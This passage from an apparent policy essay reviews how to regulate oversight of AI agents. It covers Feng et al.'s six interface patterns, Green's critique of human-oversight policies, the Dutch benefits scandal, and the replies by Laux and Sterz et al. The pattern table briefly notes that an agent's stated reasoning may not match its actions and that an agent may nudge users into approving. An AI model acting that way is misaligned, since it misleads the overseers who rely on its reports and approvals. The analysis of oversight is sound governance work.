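In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue for a more direct approach, which is to write particular interface features into law. They examined 22 agent systems, including Claude Code, Operator, Magentic-UI, CowPilot and Cocoa (Feng also led the work on Cocoa). They tried the systems where they could, read papers, watched demonstrations and grouped screenshots by function, which gave them six patterns.

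| Pattern | What the user gets | A difficulty in regulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step record to follow live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not match what the model did |
| Control transfer | Ways to pause the agent or take over | Someone must decide what happens to half-finished actions |
| Watch mode | Compulsory supervision on sensitive sites | People can watch without paying attention |
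| Custom rules | Control over when the agent asks for approval | The agent may misread a vague rule or nudge the user to approve |
| Editable memory | A way to see and correct what the agent has stored about her | Developers can bury the option in a menu |
| Sandbox display | Signs that the agent is sealed off from the rest of the computer, and that the seal is holding | A poor indicator could reassure people wrongly |

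Feng and colleagues argue that rules about the interface also force companies to change the underlying system. A company can't offer a working pause button unless the agent can stop cleanly, and can't display the state of a sandbox without monitoring it. Laws already regulate interfaces this way, for instance by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails.

The first pattern comes closest to a duty to display the stages. But Feng and colleagues wouldn't put it first, because they want regulators to start with features that companies have little reason to build voluntarily. Many agents already show their steps because users like it, but few show whether their sandbox is still secure.

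Such a rule would need exact definitions. The paper describes watch mode as a state in which Operator stops taking screenshots, but OpenAI said in its launch announcement that this happens during takeover. A company could comply with one version of the rule and break the other. The paper also suggests regulating the number of clicks needed to reach the agent's memory. It calls for a "minimum number", but presumably means a maximum. Even a maximum might not help keyboard users, who could have to press Tab 40 times to reach something that takes two clicks with a mouse.

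The survey shows that these features exist, but it didn't test whether they help anyone. In the Magentic-UI experiments, people had a full record of the agent's steps and still accepted many wrong answers. Feng and colleagues recommend testing how any rule affects users, and cite the EU's experience with online consent as a warning. Cookie pop-ups gave people a formal choice, but many learned to click whatever closed them. A law that required more permission prompts could easily cause the same approval fatigue.

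Feng and colleagues cite disability law as a precedent for regulating interfaces, but none of their six patterns includes an accessibility requirement, and each would need one. For example, a visible plan would satisfy the pattern even if a screen reader couldn't read it, and a blind case handler couldn't use that plan to oversee the tool.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green rejects the assumption behind most of these rules, that people can catch an algorithm's errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that the evidence suggests people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. The second is that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. Because a person will be checking it, an agency can buy a system it would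 otherwise have had to reject. When the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame that person for missing the error.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits this description. The tax authority used a risk model to select applications for manual review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the civil servants who did the reviews got no information about why the model had given a high score, so they had very little to base their judgment on.

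Green proposes making institutions responsible instead, in two steps. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval. The benefits office would have to run something like the test with 20 misplaced files before buying the system, and publish the result.

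Article 14 of the AI Act aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. On paper, then, the overseer is a last safeguard and doesn't excuse a bad system. But under the exemption for medical summaries, the promise of human review helps to free a system from those requirements.

Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but think oversight can be improved. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail, as democracies do with officials. His principles include having overseers justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve and having several people decide together. Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024),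 set out four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The Dutch reviewers lacked suitable access to information. An interface can supply much of the power and information an overseer needs, but it can't do much about a handler who is exhausted or whose manager rewards speed.

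These replies weaken Green's conclusion less than they may seem to. He objects to assuming that oversight works, and it is still an assumption that a better design will work until someone tests it with the people who will do the overseeing. The studies of agents support him, since clearer interfaces didn't always help people catch more errors. Trace2Flow's graph is somewhat encouraging, though.

The second half of Green's remedy, public approval, is harder to assess. It would expose weak evidence, but it takes time, and a majority could approve a system that treats a small group badly, such as applicants without a fixed address. A benefits office in either jurisdiction could act on the first half now, without public approval, by testing its handlers with planted errors and publishing the results, although neither the AI Act nor the UK rules require it to.
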